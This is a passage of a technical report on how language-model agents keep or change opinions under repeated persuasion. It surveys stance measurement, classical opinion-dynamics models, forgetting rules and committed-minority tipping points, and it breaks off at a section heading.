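# Belief persistence and opinion change in language-model agents under repeated persuasion

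## What an agent's belief is and how models of opinion change work

A language-model agent is a language model that a developer or researcher has given a role, some memory and repeated turns to read and write messages. Such agents debate one another to reach better answers, stand in for people in simulated discussions, and post on their own networks. An agent that enters an exchange with an opinion may keep it, gradually move away from it or give it up. Social scientists and mathematicians have modelled the same outcomes in groups of people since the 1950s, and researchers now use those models to describe agents.

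The weight an agent gives to new arguments can determine whether it keeps its opinion or reverses it. In *Belief Engine*, Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026) started an agent in favour of the proposition "We should introduce compulsory voting", at about +0.93 on a scale from −1 (full opposition) to +1 (full support), and sent it counter-arguments for fifteen rounds. A formula outside the language model computed the agent's opinion, so the researchers could set the weight given to new arguments. With a low weight, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini ended at +0.81. With the highest weight, it ended at −0.49, and agents running on Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B ended close to −1. Intermediate weights gave results in between. An ordinary agent has no such setting, but its behaviour still implies some weighting of old opinion against new argument. Finding that weighting requires both a way to measure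 opinions and a model of how they change.

### The parts of an agent

A language model generates text from its *context window*, the text it can take into account at one time, which includes its instructions, earlier messages and any notes. The model's trained parameters normally stay fixed during a discussion, so an opinion can last from one message to the next only through the text in the window or through leanings left by training. An *external memory* is a store outside the model, from which a program copies selected items back into the window. *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared two memory designs: a cumulative memory, which appended every message that an agent wrote or read, and a reflective memory, which kept a compact summary that the model revised after each new experience. A summary may well leave out an argument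 that would have changed the agent's opinion or kept it stable.

The *persona* is the character that the instructions tell the model to play. Chuang and colleagues wrote personas with a name, age, gender, ethnicity, education, occupation and political leaning, plus a line such as "Initial Belief: Neutral". Some experimenters state the persona once. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) restated it, including the opinion, in the prompt before every post, along with up to ten posts from neighbouring agents and a rolling history of the agent's own earlier justifications. An agent prompted this way may repeat its starting opinion simply because the prompt still contains it, and Probine and colleagues list these reminders as a limitation of their results.

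A *round* is one cycle of reading and writing, and the number of messages an agent reads per round varies considerably between studies. Chuang and colleagues ran ten agents for 100 steps, with one writer and one reader per step, so each agent read about ten messages in all. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Akbar, Platnick and colleagues, 2026), twenty agents each spoke once per round to all the others, so each agent read 380 messages over twenty rounds. The number of rounds is therefore a poor guide to how much persuasion agents faced in different studies.

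### Stance, belief, persistence and responsiveness

A *stance* is a number that measures how strongly an agent supports or opposes a stated proposition. Yang and colleagues use a scale from −1 to 1, Chuang and colleagues use five steps from −2 to 2, and Akbar and colleagues use a probability from 0 to 1. As Yang and colleagues point out, two agents can have the same stance for different reasons, and the number leaves out partial agreement on sub-issues and trust in the speaker.

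This report uses *belief* operationally, to mean the state that a stance expresses. For most agents, an observer infers that state from what the agent writes or does. For a few, including those of Yang and colleagues and Akbar and colleagues, a program stores it outside the language model and updates it by rule. Neither usage implies anything about inner experience. An observer can compare a stored belief with what the agent writes, but studying stored beliefs answers a narrower question. Yang and colleagues state that their stance curves show how their own rule behaves, not how an unconstrained model would form beliefs.

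*Persistence* is how much of an agent's earlier stance survives later messages. *Responsiveness* is how far and how fast the stance moves when new and relevant evidence arrives. These are separate properties, so an agent can have both or neither. An agent that keeps its stance through the tenth repetition of a weak objection and then changes it in response to a good new argument is both persistent and responsive. An agent whose stance wanders at random is neither. Telling these agents apart requires knowing what the messages contained as well as how the stance moved. Opinion questions are harder to judge because they have no answer key, so neither keeping nor changing a stance is an error in itself.

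### Ways to read a stance

The easiest way to measure an agent's belief is to ask the agent. Akbar and colleagues had each agent rate itself from 0 to 100 after every round, as a check on the stored belief. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) asked for a ranked list of five answers with a probability for each. Chuang and colleagues let the agent react in its own words and had a second model sort the reaction into one of five grades. The form of the question affects how much change is measured. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had one model try to persuade another over ten rounds. When the persuader relied on factual information, GPT-5's choice between two opposed statements shifted in 72.7% of cases, while its rating on a scale from 0 to 100 moved by 29.4 points on average. A forced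 choice misses any movement that stops short of the midpoint and records even a small step across it as a change of sides.

Answer probabilities provide more detail than the chosen answer alone. Before a model writes its answer, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and where the developer exposes these figures, a researcher can compare the probabilities of "A" and "B". Qian (2026) did this in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* with two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, as they debated survey questions. The probability of the option that Qwen3.8-27B held was 45.9% when the model saw only the question, and 93.0% once its own answer was in the context. Nothing a debating partner wrote produced a comparable shift. A high probability can thus reflect little more than having already answered, and a probability this close to 100% has little room to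 rise if the model becomes more convinced. Qian describes these figures as probabilities of the next answer in a given context and does not treat them as measurements of lasting belief.

A third option is an outside judge, usually another language model, which reads a message and returns a score. It works with any agent and needs no access to the agent's internals. Yang and colleagues assigned stances to an agent, had it write, and scored the text with a judge that was not given the assignment. Scores and assignments correlated at 0.959, with slight compression at the extremes. However, Akbar and colleagues found that judge models tend to state overconfident probabilities, and corrected for this with 100 sample messages that one person had labelled by hand. The correction adjusts only confidence, so it does not remove a judge's bias towards one side of the question. Even an accurate judge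 measures only the text, so an agent that plays its persona well will score as if it held the persona's beliefs.

Probine and colleagues did without a judge's verdict and used text embeddings, which represent a passage as a list of numbers so that passages with similar content point in similar directions. They took each post's similarity to a reference text in favour of the proposition and subtracted its similarity to a reference text against:

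$$z = \mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{t}, \mathbf{a}_{\text{pro}}) - \mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{t}, \mathbf{a}_{\text{anti}})$$

Here $z$ is the stance, $\mathbf{t}$ the embedding of the post, $\mathbf{a}_{\text{pro}}$ and $\mathbf{a}_{\text{anti}}$ the embeddings of the two reference texts, and sim the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. The method is fast and gives the same score every time, but the score depends on the choice of reference texts. Probine and colleagues warn that their agents' apparent shared leaning may partly come from the measure. Two smaller choices directly affect measured persistence. An agent that posted nothing in a time step kept its previous score, so its stance was counted as unchanged. Before an agent's first post, the researchers scored its persona prompt instead, so the first recorded change may partly reflect the difference between a prompt and a post.

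A model's opinions can also be inferred from its behaviour. Geng and colleagues gave models tasks in which the choice of a tool or action implied a position, much as booking a vegan restaurant suggests sympathy with veganism. After debates between two models, GPT-5's stated choices had shifted in 54.7% of cases and Claude-4-Sonnet's in 24.9%, but their actions had shifted at nearly the same rate, 40.6% and 40.0%. Under one-sided persuasion, stated positions changed within the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. Actions are imperfect evidence of opinion, because the demands of the task and the model's safety training also shape them. Geng and colleagues add that a model's statements and actions need not match what it represents internally.

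### When the words change and the position does not

With all five methods, an agent's statements can change without its belief changing. Yang and colleagues note that an agent's messages may grow more moderate because it accepted an argument, drifted from its persona, began to echo its partner, or expressed a leaning from training. The transcript can look the same in every case. Apparent stubbornness is also hard to interpret, since an agent may seem unmoved only because its memory supplied different material this time.

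Qian's experiment measured the gap between the agreement models express and the changes in their answers. Committees of two or three models first answered 50 survey questions independently, then replied to one another under instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile. At every turn, each member reported how far it agreed with the message it was answering and separately gave its current answer to the survey question. Across committees, members reported strong agreement in 70.7 to 96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and in 9.5 to 19.3% under hostile ones. An outside judge mostly confirmed these labels from the text, so the hostility was present in the writing. Yet in two-member debates, members switched options in only about 4 to 5% of turns, and over a whole debate they kept their initial option in more than 90% of comparisons.

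In one exchange, for example, two models both completely disagreed with the statement that a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. One model challenged two of the other's reasons. The other accepted both corrections and rewrote its explanation, but did not change its answer. An observer who read only the concessions would report that the persuasion had succeeded.

An agent's stated agreement is still sometimes informative. When a member declared strong agreement with a partner's pushback, it switched options in 55 to 100% of cases, depending on the committee (based on 16 to 20 turns each). Qian's results also don't prove that the models were immovable. The members had the same prompt and much the same knowledge, so they had little to tell each other, whereas Geng and colleagues chose their safety questions because the paired models disagreed on them. Qian's experiment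 does show that counting expressions of agreement and counting changed answers measure different things, so studies using these methods may reach opposite conclusions about the same debate.

### Three classical models

The classical models of opinion change use a single number for both the opinion an agent holds and the one it communicates. This makes them crude descriptions of conversation, but it also makes the consequences of their assumptions very clear. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) traces the two averaging models below to work done between the 1950s and the 1990s.

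The oldest carries the name of the statistician Morris DeGroot, who gave it its general form in 1974. Each agent replaces its stance with a weighted average of everyone's current stances:

$$x_i(k+1) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{ij}\, x_j(k)$$

Here $x_i(k)$ is the stance of agent $i$ after round $k$, $n$ is the number of agents, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$. Weights are never negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1. Agent $i$ gives weight $w_{ii}$ to its own current stance.

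If two agents start at 0.9 and 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each weighs itself and the other equally, both compute 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 and agree after one round. DeGroot averaging usually leads to agreement, but not always. If each agent instead gives all its weight to the other, the two swap stances every round and never agree. The survey *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020) states that a group reaches consensus from any starting point if and only if, after some number of rounds, at least one agent's initial opinion carries positive weight in every agent's stance.

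Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added a lasting pull back to the start, the effect called *anchoring*:

$$x_i(k+1) = \lambda_i \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{ij}\, x_j(k) + (1-\lambda_i)\, x_i(0)$$

The new symbol $\lambda_i$, between 0 and 1, is the agent's *susceptibility*, the weight it gives to the averaged opinions relative to its own initial stance $x_i(0)$. The formula is the same as DeGroot's when $\lambda_i = 1$, and the agent never moves when $\lambda_i = 0$. With susceptibility 0.5, the agent that began at 0.9 moves to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70, and the other moves to 0.30. The average of the two is still 0.5, so further rounds leave them where they are. Each final stance is three quarters the agent's own starting opinion and one quarter the other's, whereas DeGroot averaging weighted the two equally.

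Anchoring is easy to confuse with slow convergence. If two DeGroot agents each put a weight of 0.9 on their own current stance and 0.1 on the other's, they are at about 0.705 and 0.295 after three rounds, almost exactly where the anchored pair settled. After ten rounds they are at 0.54 and 0.46 and still converging. Researchers who stopped the experiment at round three could not tell whether the disagreement would last. Agreement after a single round can also be temporary. If two agents with susceptibility 0.5 listen only to each other and give their own current stance no weight, they meet at 0.5 after one round but return to 0.70 and 0.30 after the second.

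Neither formula includes evidence. An agent changes its opinion because another agent holds one, whatever reasons come with it. Lowering $\lambda_i$ makes an opinion more persistent under repeated pressure, but it also reduces the effect of a decisive new argument by the same factor. The next section covers how fast old evidence fades, which is a separate quantity.

*Bounded-confidence* models make influence depend on distance. In the version of Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, an agent averages only the opinions that lie close enough to its own:

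$$x_i(k+1) = \frac{1}{|N_i(k)|} \sum_{j \in N_i(k)} x_j(k), \qquad N_i(k) = \{\, j : |x_i(k) - x_j(k)| \le r \,\}$$

The set $N_i(k)$ contains every agent whose stance in round $k$ is within distance $r$ of agent $i$'s, including agent $i$, and $|N_i(k)|$ is the number of agents in it. With $r$ = 0.45, the agents at 0.9 and 0.1 ignore each other and never move. If a third agent starts at 0.5, both outer agents are within range of it and move to 0.7 and 0.3. They are then within range of each other, and all three meet at 0.5 in the next round. With $r$ = 0.3, adding the third agent would have made no difference. Probine and colleagues use a variant of this rule in which influence decreases smoothly with distance and never reaches zero.

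### Why no opinion leaves the initial range

In the DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen models, no agent's stance can rise above the highest initial stance in the group or fall below the lowest, and this restriction has become a useful test.

The proof goes round by round, and *Multiagent Social Influence* (2025) sets it out for the DeGroot model. Call the lowest initial stance $m$ and the highest $M$. At the start every stance lies between them, by definition. Now suppose that this is still true after round $k$. Because the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, replacing every stance in the average by $M$ can only raise the result or leave it unchanged:

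$$\sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(k) \;\le\; \sum_j w_{ij}\, M \;=\; M$$

Let $m$ and $M$ be the lowest and highest initial stances, and suppose that all stances after round $k$ lie between them. The Friedkin-Johnsen formula mixes a weighted average of those stances, which is at most $M$, with the agent's initial stance, which is also at most $M$. The mixture therefore cannot exceed $\lambda_i M + (1-\lambda_i) M = M$. The same step with $m$ gives the lower limit, so the stances after round $k+1$ also lie between $m$ and $M$, and the argument repeats for every later round. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) calls this the containment property and lists it among the basic facts about the Friedkin-Johnsen model. Bounded-confidence averaging has this property for the same reason. Pokharel and Dantu note that when agents spread their probability over several possible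 answers, the limits apply to each answer separately.

The proof does not depend on the size of the weights, the shape of the network or the number of rounds, so the result is a sharp test. If three agents start at 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 and one later reaches 0.90, no choice of weights or susceptibilities can explain it. Either the measurement is off, which is a real possibility with a noisy judge or a self-rating that depends on wording, or something other than the group's initial opinions is influencing the agent. That influence could be an argument nobody had considered at the outset, or *model bias*, a pull towards an opinion that comes from the model's training and not from its assigned initial stance. In recorded discussions, whether agents stay inside the range differs from one model family to another.

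## Theory: when forgetting weakens a belief and when it preserves one

In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, the pull towards an agent's initial stance is an assumption. A rule that only counts evidence can produce the same pull without assuming it if old evidence fades, so forgetting keeps the agent close to its initial stance. Under a slightly different rule with the same forgetting factor, the initial stance has almost no effect after twenty messages.

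### Counting evidence

The belief store that Akbar and colleagues placed outside the language model holds two numbers for a proposition: α for accumulated support and β for accumulated opposition. Statisticians call these *pseudo-counts*, because they work like tallies of observations even when some of the observations are imaginary. The stance $b$ is the supporting share of the total:

$$b = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

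The agent starts with counts $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ before it hears anything. Their sum is the *prior strength* κ, the amount of imaginary earlier evidence behind the initial stance $b_0 = \alpha_0/\kappa$. An agent with counts of 12.8 and 3.2 starts at 0.8 with κ = 16. An agent with counts of 0.8 and 0.2 also starts at 0.8, but with κ = 1, so its stance is much easier to change.

Each message has an evidence value $e$ between 0 (full opposition) and 1 (full support), and a weight $w$. Akbar and colleagues update the counts as follows:

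$$\alpha' = \alpha_0 + \gamma(\alpha-\alpha_0) + we, \qquad \beta' = \beta_0 + \gamma(\beta-\beta_0) + w(1-e)$$

The *forgetting factor* γ is the share of old evidence that remains after an update, so γ = 1 means the agent forgets nothing. The difference $\alpha-\alpha_0$ is the support gathered since the start. Forgetting reduces only this difference and leaves $\alpha_0$ unchanged.

Akbar and colleagues set $w$ = 1 and γ = 0.7. When the agent with κ = 16 receives a message with $e$ = 0.2, its counts become 13.0 and 4.0, and its stance drops from 0.80 to 0.76. A second such message brings the counts to 13.14 and 4.56 and the stance to 0.74. The agent with κ = 1 falls to 0.50 after the first message.

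Like the classical models, the rule averages in every message, regardless of the quality of its argument. A balanced message, with $e$ = 0.5, still moves the first agent from 0.80 to 0.78, and even an ally who argues at 0.7 slightly lowers the agent's stance. An agent that follows this rule behaves exactly like a Friedkin-Johnsen agent.

### From counts to a Friedkin-Johnsen step

Adding the two update lines together makes $e$ cancel, which leaves a rule for the total count $n = \alpha+\beta$:

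$$n' = \kappa + \gamma(n-\kappa) + w$$

The evidence gathered since the start is therefore $w$ after one message, $w + \gamma w$ after two, $w + \gamma w + \gamma^2 w$ after three, and so on. For γ below 1 this sum has a ceiling. After $c$ messages the count is

$$n_c = \kappa + w\,\frac{1-\gamma^c}{1-\gamma} \;\longrightarrow\; \kappa + \frac{w}{1-\gamma}$$

With $w$ = 1 and γ = 0.7, an agent never holds more than 3.33 messages' worth of gathered evidence, however many messages it reads, so the count of an agent with κ = 16 levels off at 19.33. With γ = 1, the count is $\kappa + wc$ and grows for as long as the discussion lasts.

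The count depends on the number of messages received, not their content, so an agent is exactly as open to the next message after reading twenty contradictory ones as after reading twenty unanimous ones. Forgetting is also fast when many agents talk. In a group of twenty, an agent hears nineteen messages per round, so by a speaker's next turn, its previous message retains only 0.7^19, or about 0.1%, of its weight with listeners.

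To find the new stance, write $\alpha$ as $bn$ and $\alpha_0$ as $\kappa b_0$, and divide the updated support by the updated count:

$$b' = \frac{\kappa(1-\gamma)\,b_0 + \gamma n\,b + w\,e}{n'}$$

The three coefficients in the numerator add up to $n'$, so the new stance is a weighted average of the initial stance, the current stance and the message. Akbar and colleagues rearrange this to show the two forces separately:

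$$b' = b + \eta\,(e-b) + \rho\,(b_0-b), \qquad \eta = \frac{w}{n'}, \quad \rho = \frac{\kappa(1-\gamma)}{n'}$$

The η term moves the stance towards the message, and the ρ term pulls it back towards the initial stance. The update is a Friedkin-Johnsen step with susceptibility 1 − ρ. Once the count has levelled off, an agent with κ = 16 gives 5% of the weight to the new message, 70% to its current stance and 25% to its initial stance. With κ = 1, these weights are 23%, 70% and 7%.

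If γ = 1, ρ is zero and the anchor disappears, so nothing pulls the agent's belief back. The agent still becomes harder to move, because each new message is a smaller part of a growing total.

### The permanent weight of the initial stance

When messages keep arriving with the same evidence value, the stance stops moving at the point where the two forces cancel. Setting $b' = b$ gives

$$b^* = a\,b_0 + (1-a)\,e, \qquad a = \frac{\kappa(1-\gamma)}{\kappa(1-\gamma)+w}$$

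The quantity $a$ is the permanent weight of the initial stance, and it equals the prior strength divided by the level at which the count settles. The weight is permanent because the initial evidence never fades and the gathered evidence never exceeds its ceiling.

With $w$ = 1 and γ = 0.7, the permanent weight is 4.8/5.8, or about 0.83, for κ = 16 and 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23, for κ = 1. If an agent starts at 0.8 and keeps receiving messages at 0.2, it settles near 0.70 with κ = 16 and near 0.34 with κ = 1. The agent with κ = 16 is within 0.003 of its final value after ten messages. An endless series of messages at 0 would leave that agent only slightly lower, at 0.66.

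Without forgetting, the initial stance has weight $\kappa/(\kappa+wc)$ after $c$ messages. For κ = 16, that weight is one half after 16 messages and 14% after 100, when the stance is near 0.28 and still falling towards 0.2. A larger κ only delays the fall. Akbar and colleagues conclude that with γ = 1 no choice of prior strengths can sustain disagreement in a connected group. The delay can still mislead an observer, as slow DeGroot averaging can, because an agent with κ = 1,000 would look immovable for the whole of a typical experiment.

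Better memory thus weakens the starting position, and the effect is strong near γ = 1. For κ = 16 and $w$ = 1, the permanent weight is 0.89 at γ = 0.5, 0.62 at γ = 0.9 and 0.44 at γ = 0.95. To choose their setting, Akbar and colleagues ran the update rule without a language model in a group with stubborn camps (κ = 16) at the two extremes and pliable agents (κ = 1) between them. The variance of the final stances was 0.00009 at γ = 1, which is close to complete agreement, compared with 0.056 at γ = 0.7 and 0.066 at γ = 0.5. A second group, in which no agent was stubborn, reached consensus at every value of γ, so forgetting preserves disagreement only if agents give substantial weight to their starting positions.

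Whether forgetting is a fault depends on the messages. Full accumulation (γ = 1) is correct Bayesian reasoning if every message is an independent observation of something that stays the same. But in a discussion, much of what an agent hears repeats what it has already heard, and a rule that forgets nothing counts each repetition as new evidence.

### Fading the initial stance as well

A small change to the rule reverses the result. Suppose that the agent discounts its entire belief at each message, including the evidence it started with:

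$$\alpha' = \gamma\alpha + we, \qquad \beta' = \gamma\beta + w(1-e)$$

We call this *total forgetting*, and the rule of Akbar and colleagues *anchored forgetting*. Under total forgetting, the initial count shrinks to $\kappa\gamma^c$ after $c$ messages. With γ = 0.7, ten messages leave 3% of it. A strong prior lasts a little longer than this suggests, because the gathered evidence is small too. With κ = 16, what remains of the initial count still makes up 12% of the stance after ten messages and 0.4% after twenty.

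The table shows one agent, with κ = 16, $w$ = 1 and an initial stance of 0.8, under all three regimes. We calculated this comparison from the formulas above; it is not a published result. In the last two rows, the agent receives ten messages on one side and then ten on the other.

| Messages heard | No forgetting (γ = 1) | Anchored forgetting (γ = 0.7) | Total forgetting (γ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
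| 10 at 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| 20 at 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 100 at 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 10 at 0.2, then 10 at 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 10 at 0.9, then 10 at 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.22 |

Under total forgetting, the agent ends up siding with the latest speaker. The same twenty messages can leave it a supporter at 0.88 or an opponent at 0.22, depending on their order. Order matters much less under anchored forgetting, and not at all without forgetting. Both forgetting columns use the same factor, so readers cannot judge an agent's persistence from a report that it "forgets at 0.7" unless they also know what it forgets.

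Engineers and statisticians have long used both rules. *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares* (2023) describes the classical version of forgetting in recursive least squares, a standard method for updating an estimate as measurements arrive. This version is total forgetting, because it discounts the initial guess at every step along with the data. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, use a closely related rule to describe language models that predict a changing sequence. They raise the whole previous belief to the power γ, which flattens it. An agent that follows this rule also loses its assigned starting belief, but with little evidence it drifts towards treating all the possibilities as equally likely. The values of γ they fitted to real models therefore cannot simply be inserted into the formula for the permanent weight.

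*The Hierarchical Adaptive Forgetting Variational Filter* (Moens, 2018) describes a learner with anchored forgetting, which mixes its latest belief with its initial one before each observation. The learner also adjusts this mixture. When observations match its expectations, the forgetting factor (the weight on the latest belief) rises and evidence accumulates. Observations that contradict its expectations lower the factor, though a long stable period makes the learner slower to react. An agent that worked this way in a debate would rely less on its initial stance during a long run of consistent arguments, and a sudden contradiction could move it back towards that stance.

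Ordinary language-model agents have no such formula, but an experimenter's prompts may bring them closer to one rule or the other. Restating a persona before every post, as in the experiments of Probine and colleagues, keeps it recent, which resembles anchored forgetting. A persona stated once at the start of a long conversation ages with the rest of the text, which is closer to total forgetting if the model gives less weight to older text. This is only an analogy, but it gives a testable prediction: restating the persona should make the order of the arguments less important.

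### Exponential and power-law forgetting

Under both rules above, forgetting is *exponential*, meaning that evidence loses the same share of its weight with every message. Research on human memory also uses *power-law* forgetting, in which a memory loses the same share each time its age doubles. Suppose half of a memory remains after 10 units of time under either curve. After 100 units, exponential decay leaves 0.1% and power-law decay leaves 25%. After 1,000 units, power-law decay still leaves 12.5%. Power-law decay is faster at first, leaving 81% after 2 units compared with 87% for exponential decay.

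For the permanent weight, the question is whether the remembered evidence has a ceiling. Suppose that an agent's initial stance never fades, and that a message heard $u$ messages ago keeps the weight $u^{-d}$. If $d$ is greater than 1, the weights add up to a finite total and the initial stance keeps a permanent share, as with exponential forgetting. If $d$ is 1 or less, the total grows without limit. With $d$ = 0.5 and κ = 16, the share of the initial stance is 46% after 100 messages, 21% after 1,000 and 7% after 10,000. Each old message is nearly forgotten, but together they eventually outweigh the start. (These figures too are worked out here from the definitions.)

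Nurek, Kołaczek and colleagues (2024), in *CODING*, fitted both curves to data on people. Their model, CoDiNG (for Continuous-Discrete Naming Game), gives each agent two separate strengths between 0 and 1, one for opinion A and one for opinion B. When an agent expresses or hears an opinion, the strength $s$ of that opinion changes to

$$s' = \mu + (1-\mu)\, f(\Delta t)\, s, \qquad f(\Delta t) = e^{-d\,\Delta t} \;\text{ or }\; \max(1,\Delta t)^{-d}$$

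Here μ is the reinforcement from one interaction, $\Delta t$ is the time since the agent last dealt with that opinion, and $d$ is the speed of forgetting. The agent states A or B only if the two strengths differ by more than a threshold, and is otherwise "not sure". The initial strengths fade like any others, so CoDiNG has no anchor, and an agent left alone long enough becomes "not sure".

The clock in this formula restarts at every interaction. This makes no difference to exponential decay, where ten gaps of 10 units remove as much as one gap of 100, but it greatly affects power-law decay. With the curve from the example above, one gap of 100 units leaves 25% of an old strength, while ten gaps of 10 units, each of which halves it, leave 0.1%, apart from what the interactions add. Gaps of one unit or less cause no power-law forgetting. The long memory usually associated with a power law therefore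 holds in CoDiNG for opinions that nobody mentions, but not for those under steady discussion.

Nurek and colleagues used records of communication among students at the University of Notre Dame between 2011 and 2013, and surveys of the same students every semester. The best fit used power-law forgetting for five of the six survey topics and exponential forgetting for the sixth, whether the government should guarantee jobs. This is weak evidence for the power law, because in all six cases the best fit used the slowest forgetting included in the search. With the fitted power-law value, a strength would keep more than 99.99% of its size after a gap of a hundred million time units. Nurek and colleagues also found that switching forgetting off hardly changed the results at the best fit.

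Their scoring method explains some of this. Most students kept their opinions from one survey to the next (22 to 42% changed, depending on the topic and the interval), so a model that changes nothing scores well. When the researchers gave ten times the weight to students who had changed their minds, exponential forgetting fit best for three topics and the power law for the other three, in some cases with much faster forgetting. Faster forgetting also helped the model identify the students who changed. Nurek and colleagues suggest that decay erases the accumulated history that holds an agent to its current opinion. In their model, as under total forgetting, a shorter memory makes opinions easier to change.

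Faster forgetting reduced overall accuracy abruptly on the job question, where the forgetting curve was exponential, and more gradually on social security spending, where it was a power law. The topic and other settings also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the curve's shape.

The two shapes are also less distinct than they look from their formulas. *Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time* (2026) proves that combining beliefs with different forgetting rates gives a memory that decays as a mixture of exponentials. Suppose an agent keeps half of its evidence in a store that retains 50% per message and half in a store that retains 99%. It has 45% of the evidence left after ten messages and 18% after 100. A single exponential that also fell to 45% after ten messages would be at 0.04% after 100. An agent with a crowded context window and an external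 memory that forgets more slowly might well behave like this. Anchored forgetting is the limiting case, where one store holds the initial stance and retains everything.

Long memory also changes how a group moves towards agreement. In the standard bounded-confidence model of Hegselmann and Krause, opinions stop changing after a finite number of rounds. *Memory-Driven Bounded Confidence Opinion Dynamics* (2025) adds a slowly fading memory of past opinions to that model. Groups whose opinions start close together still approach consensus but never fully reach it, and the highest and lowest opinions no longer move steadily inwards.

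### Why a committed minority causes no sudden change

So far, every message has pushed in a direction fixed in advance. In a group, the messages an agent hears depend on how many others have already changed their opinions, and a few agents who never change theirs can shift the whole discussion. Some models have a *tipping point*, a critical share of the group below which this committed minority has little effect and above which the rest of the group adopts its opinion. Akbar and colleagues show that their update rule cannot produce a tipping point.

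Let a share $f$ of the group hold a stance of 1 permanently, while everyone else starts from the same lower stance. When the others are at $b$, the average message they hear is $f + (1-f)b$. Putting this in place of $e$, with no forgetting, gives

$$1-b' = (1-\eta f)(1-b)$$

Each message multiplies the distance to the committed position by $1-\eta f$, so after many messages the remaining distance is the initial distance times the product of these factors. Each factor changes smoothly with $f$, and so does the product. Adding one more committed agent therefore always moves the belief slightly closer to the committed position and never triggers a jump. Forgetting adds a term that pulls the belief back toward its starting point, but each step is still a weighted average, so the same reasoning applies.

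Forgetting does change where the majority ends up. At the resting point with forgetting, the stance is

$$b^* = \frac{a\,b_0 + (1-a)f}{a + (1-a)f}$$

A majority with κ = 4, γ = 0.7 and an initial stance of 0.2 settles at 0.23 if 5% of the group is committed, 0.26 at 10%, 0.31 at 20% and 0.40 at 40%. Without forgetting, the majority eventually goes to 1 for any committed share above zero, and the share affects only how long this takes. With κ = 4, halving the distance to 1 takes about 20 messages if 40% are committed and about 4,600 if 10% are. Anchored forgetting therefore protects a majority against a determined minority the same way it protects a single agent against a determined opponent.

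### What would produce a tipping point

A tipping point requires influence that grows faster than the number of people exerting it. *Nonlinear q-voter model with inflexible zealots* (Mobilia, 2015) illustrates this with a model in which an agent holds one of two opinions, consults $q$ randomly chosen others, and switches only if all of them hold the opposite opinion. If 10% of the population holds the minority opinion, an agent that consults one person encounters that opinion 10% of the time, but an agent that needs two people to agree finds two such people only 1% of the time. At 50%, the figures are 50% and 25%. The minority's disadvantage therefore shrinks as the minority grows, and each convert makes the next conversion easier.

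There is no critical share when $q$ = 1. Mobilia's formula gives a critical share of $3 - 2\sqrt{2}$, about 17% of the population, when $q$ = 2, and 25% when $q$ = 3. A committed minority just below the critical share wins over only a small part of the population. When $q$ = 2, a committed 10% wins over another 1.5% of the population, a committed 17% wins over about 10%, and a committed 18% wins over everyone.

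These values hold for very large populations. In a finite population, chance fluctuations eventually make the group switch even below the critical share, though the wait grows exponentially with population size. In a group of twenty agents, the threshold would therefore be blurred.

The Naming Game, which CoDiNG extends, has a similar requirement. An agent that holds B and hears A first holds both, and it drops B only if it hears A again before B. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (2011) studies this model with a committed group that supports A while everyone else starts with B. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), a survey, puts the threshold for the committed group at about 10% of the population, or anywhere from 10 to 40% when agents differ in their degree of commitment.

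A nonlinear influence rule does not guarantee a tipping point. Kitching, Ramirez and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking co-existence*, compare influence that grows faster than group size with influence that grows more slowly. Slower growth favours minorities and can prevent even committed agents from bringing about consensus. They note that experiments with people have found this slower growth, so real groups may not have a tipping point.

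For language-model agents, the proof by Akbar and colleagues covers the update rule but not the language in between. One model turns a stance into text and another turns the text back into evidence, and the pair may exaggerate. Let the function $g(b)$ be the evidence that listeners receive from a speaker at stance $b$. A group of identical agents can have two stable positions only if the slope of $g$ exceeds $1/(1-a)$ somewhere. For κ = 4 and γ = 0.7 that is a slope of 2.2, a gross exaggeration. For very pliable agents with κ = 0.1 it is 1.03. Stubbornness therefore works against tipping too, and a group of compliant agents could tip because of a slight distortion in how they write and read. (The slope condition is again worked out here. In their own runs with committed shares between 5 and 40%, Akbar and colleagues saw smooth change.)

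Researchers report tipping among language models that settle on a shared name or convention, where each agent must pick one option and cannot move part of the way. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) lists this finding next to the experiments with people, but warns that simulations with language-model agents are still unreliable because the agents are inconsistent and have their own biases. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), the researchers start a population in agreement on one convention, add agents committed to another, and run the simulation 200 times for each share of committed agents. They define the critical share as the smallest one at which the population flips in half of the runs. This procedure can return a critical share even when there is no tipping point, because a flip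 probability that rises gradually from 0 to 1 also passes one half somewhere. If there were a real tipping point, the probability would rise steeply around that share, and more steeply in larger populations.

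## Theory: how much a repeated argument should count, and the cost of steadiness

The update rules in the previous section reduce a message's weight as it ages, but they give every new message full weight, even if it repeats the previous message's argument. An agent that reads hundreds of messages about one proposition will see the same few arguments many times, so its final stance depends heavily on how it counts the repeats.

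### Ten repeats of one argument

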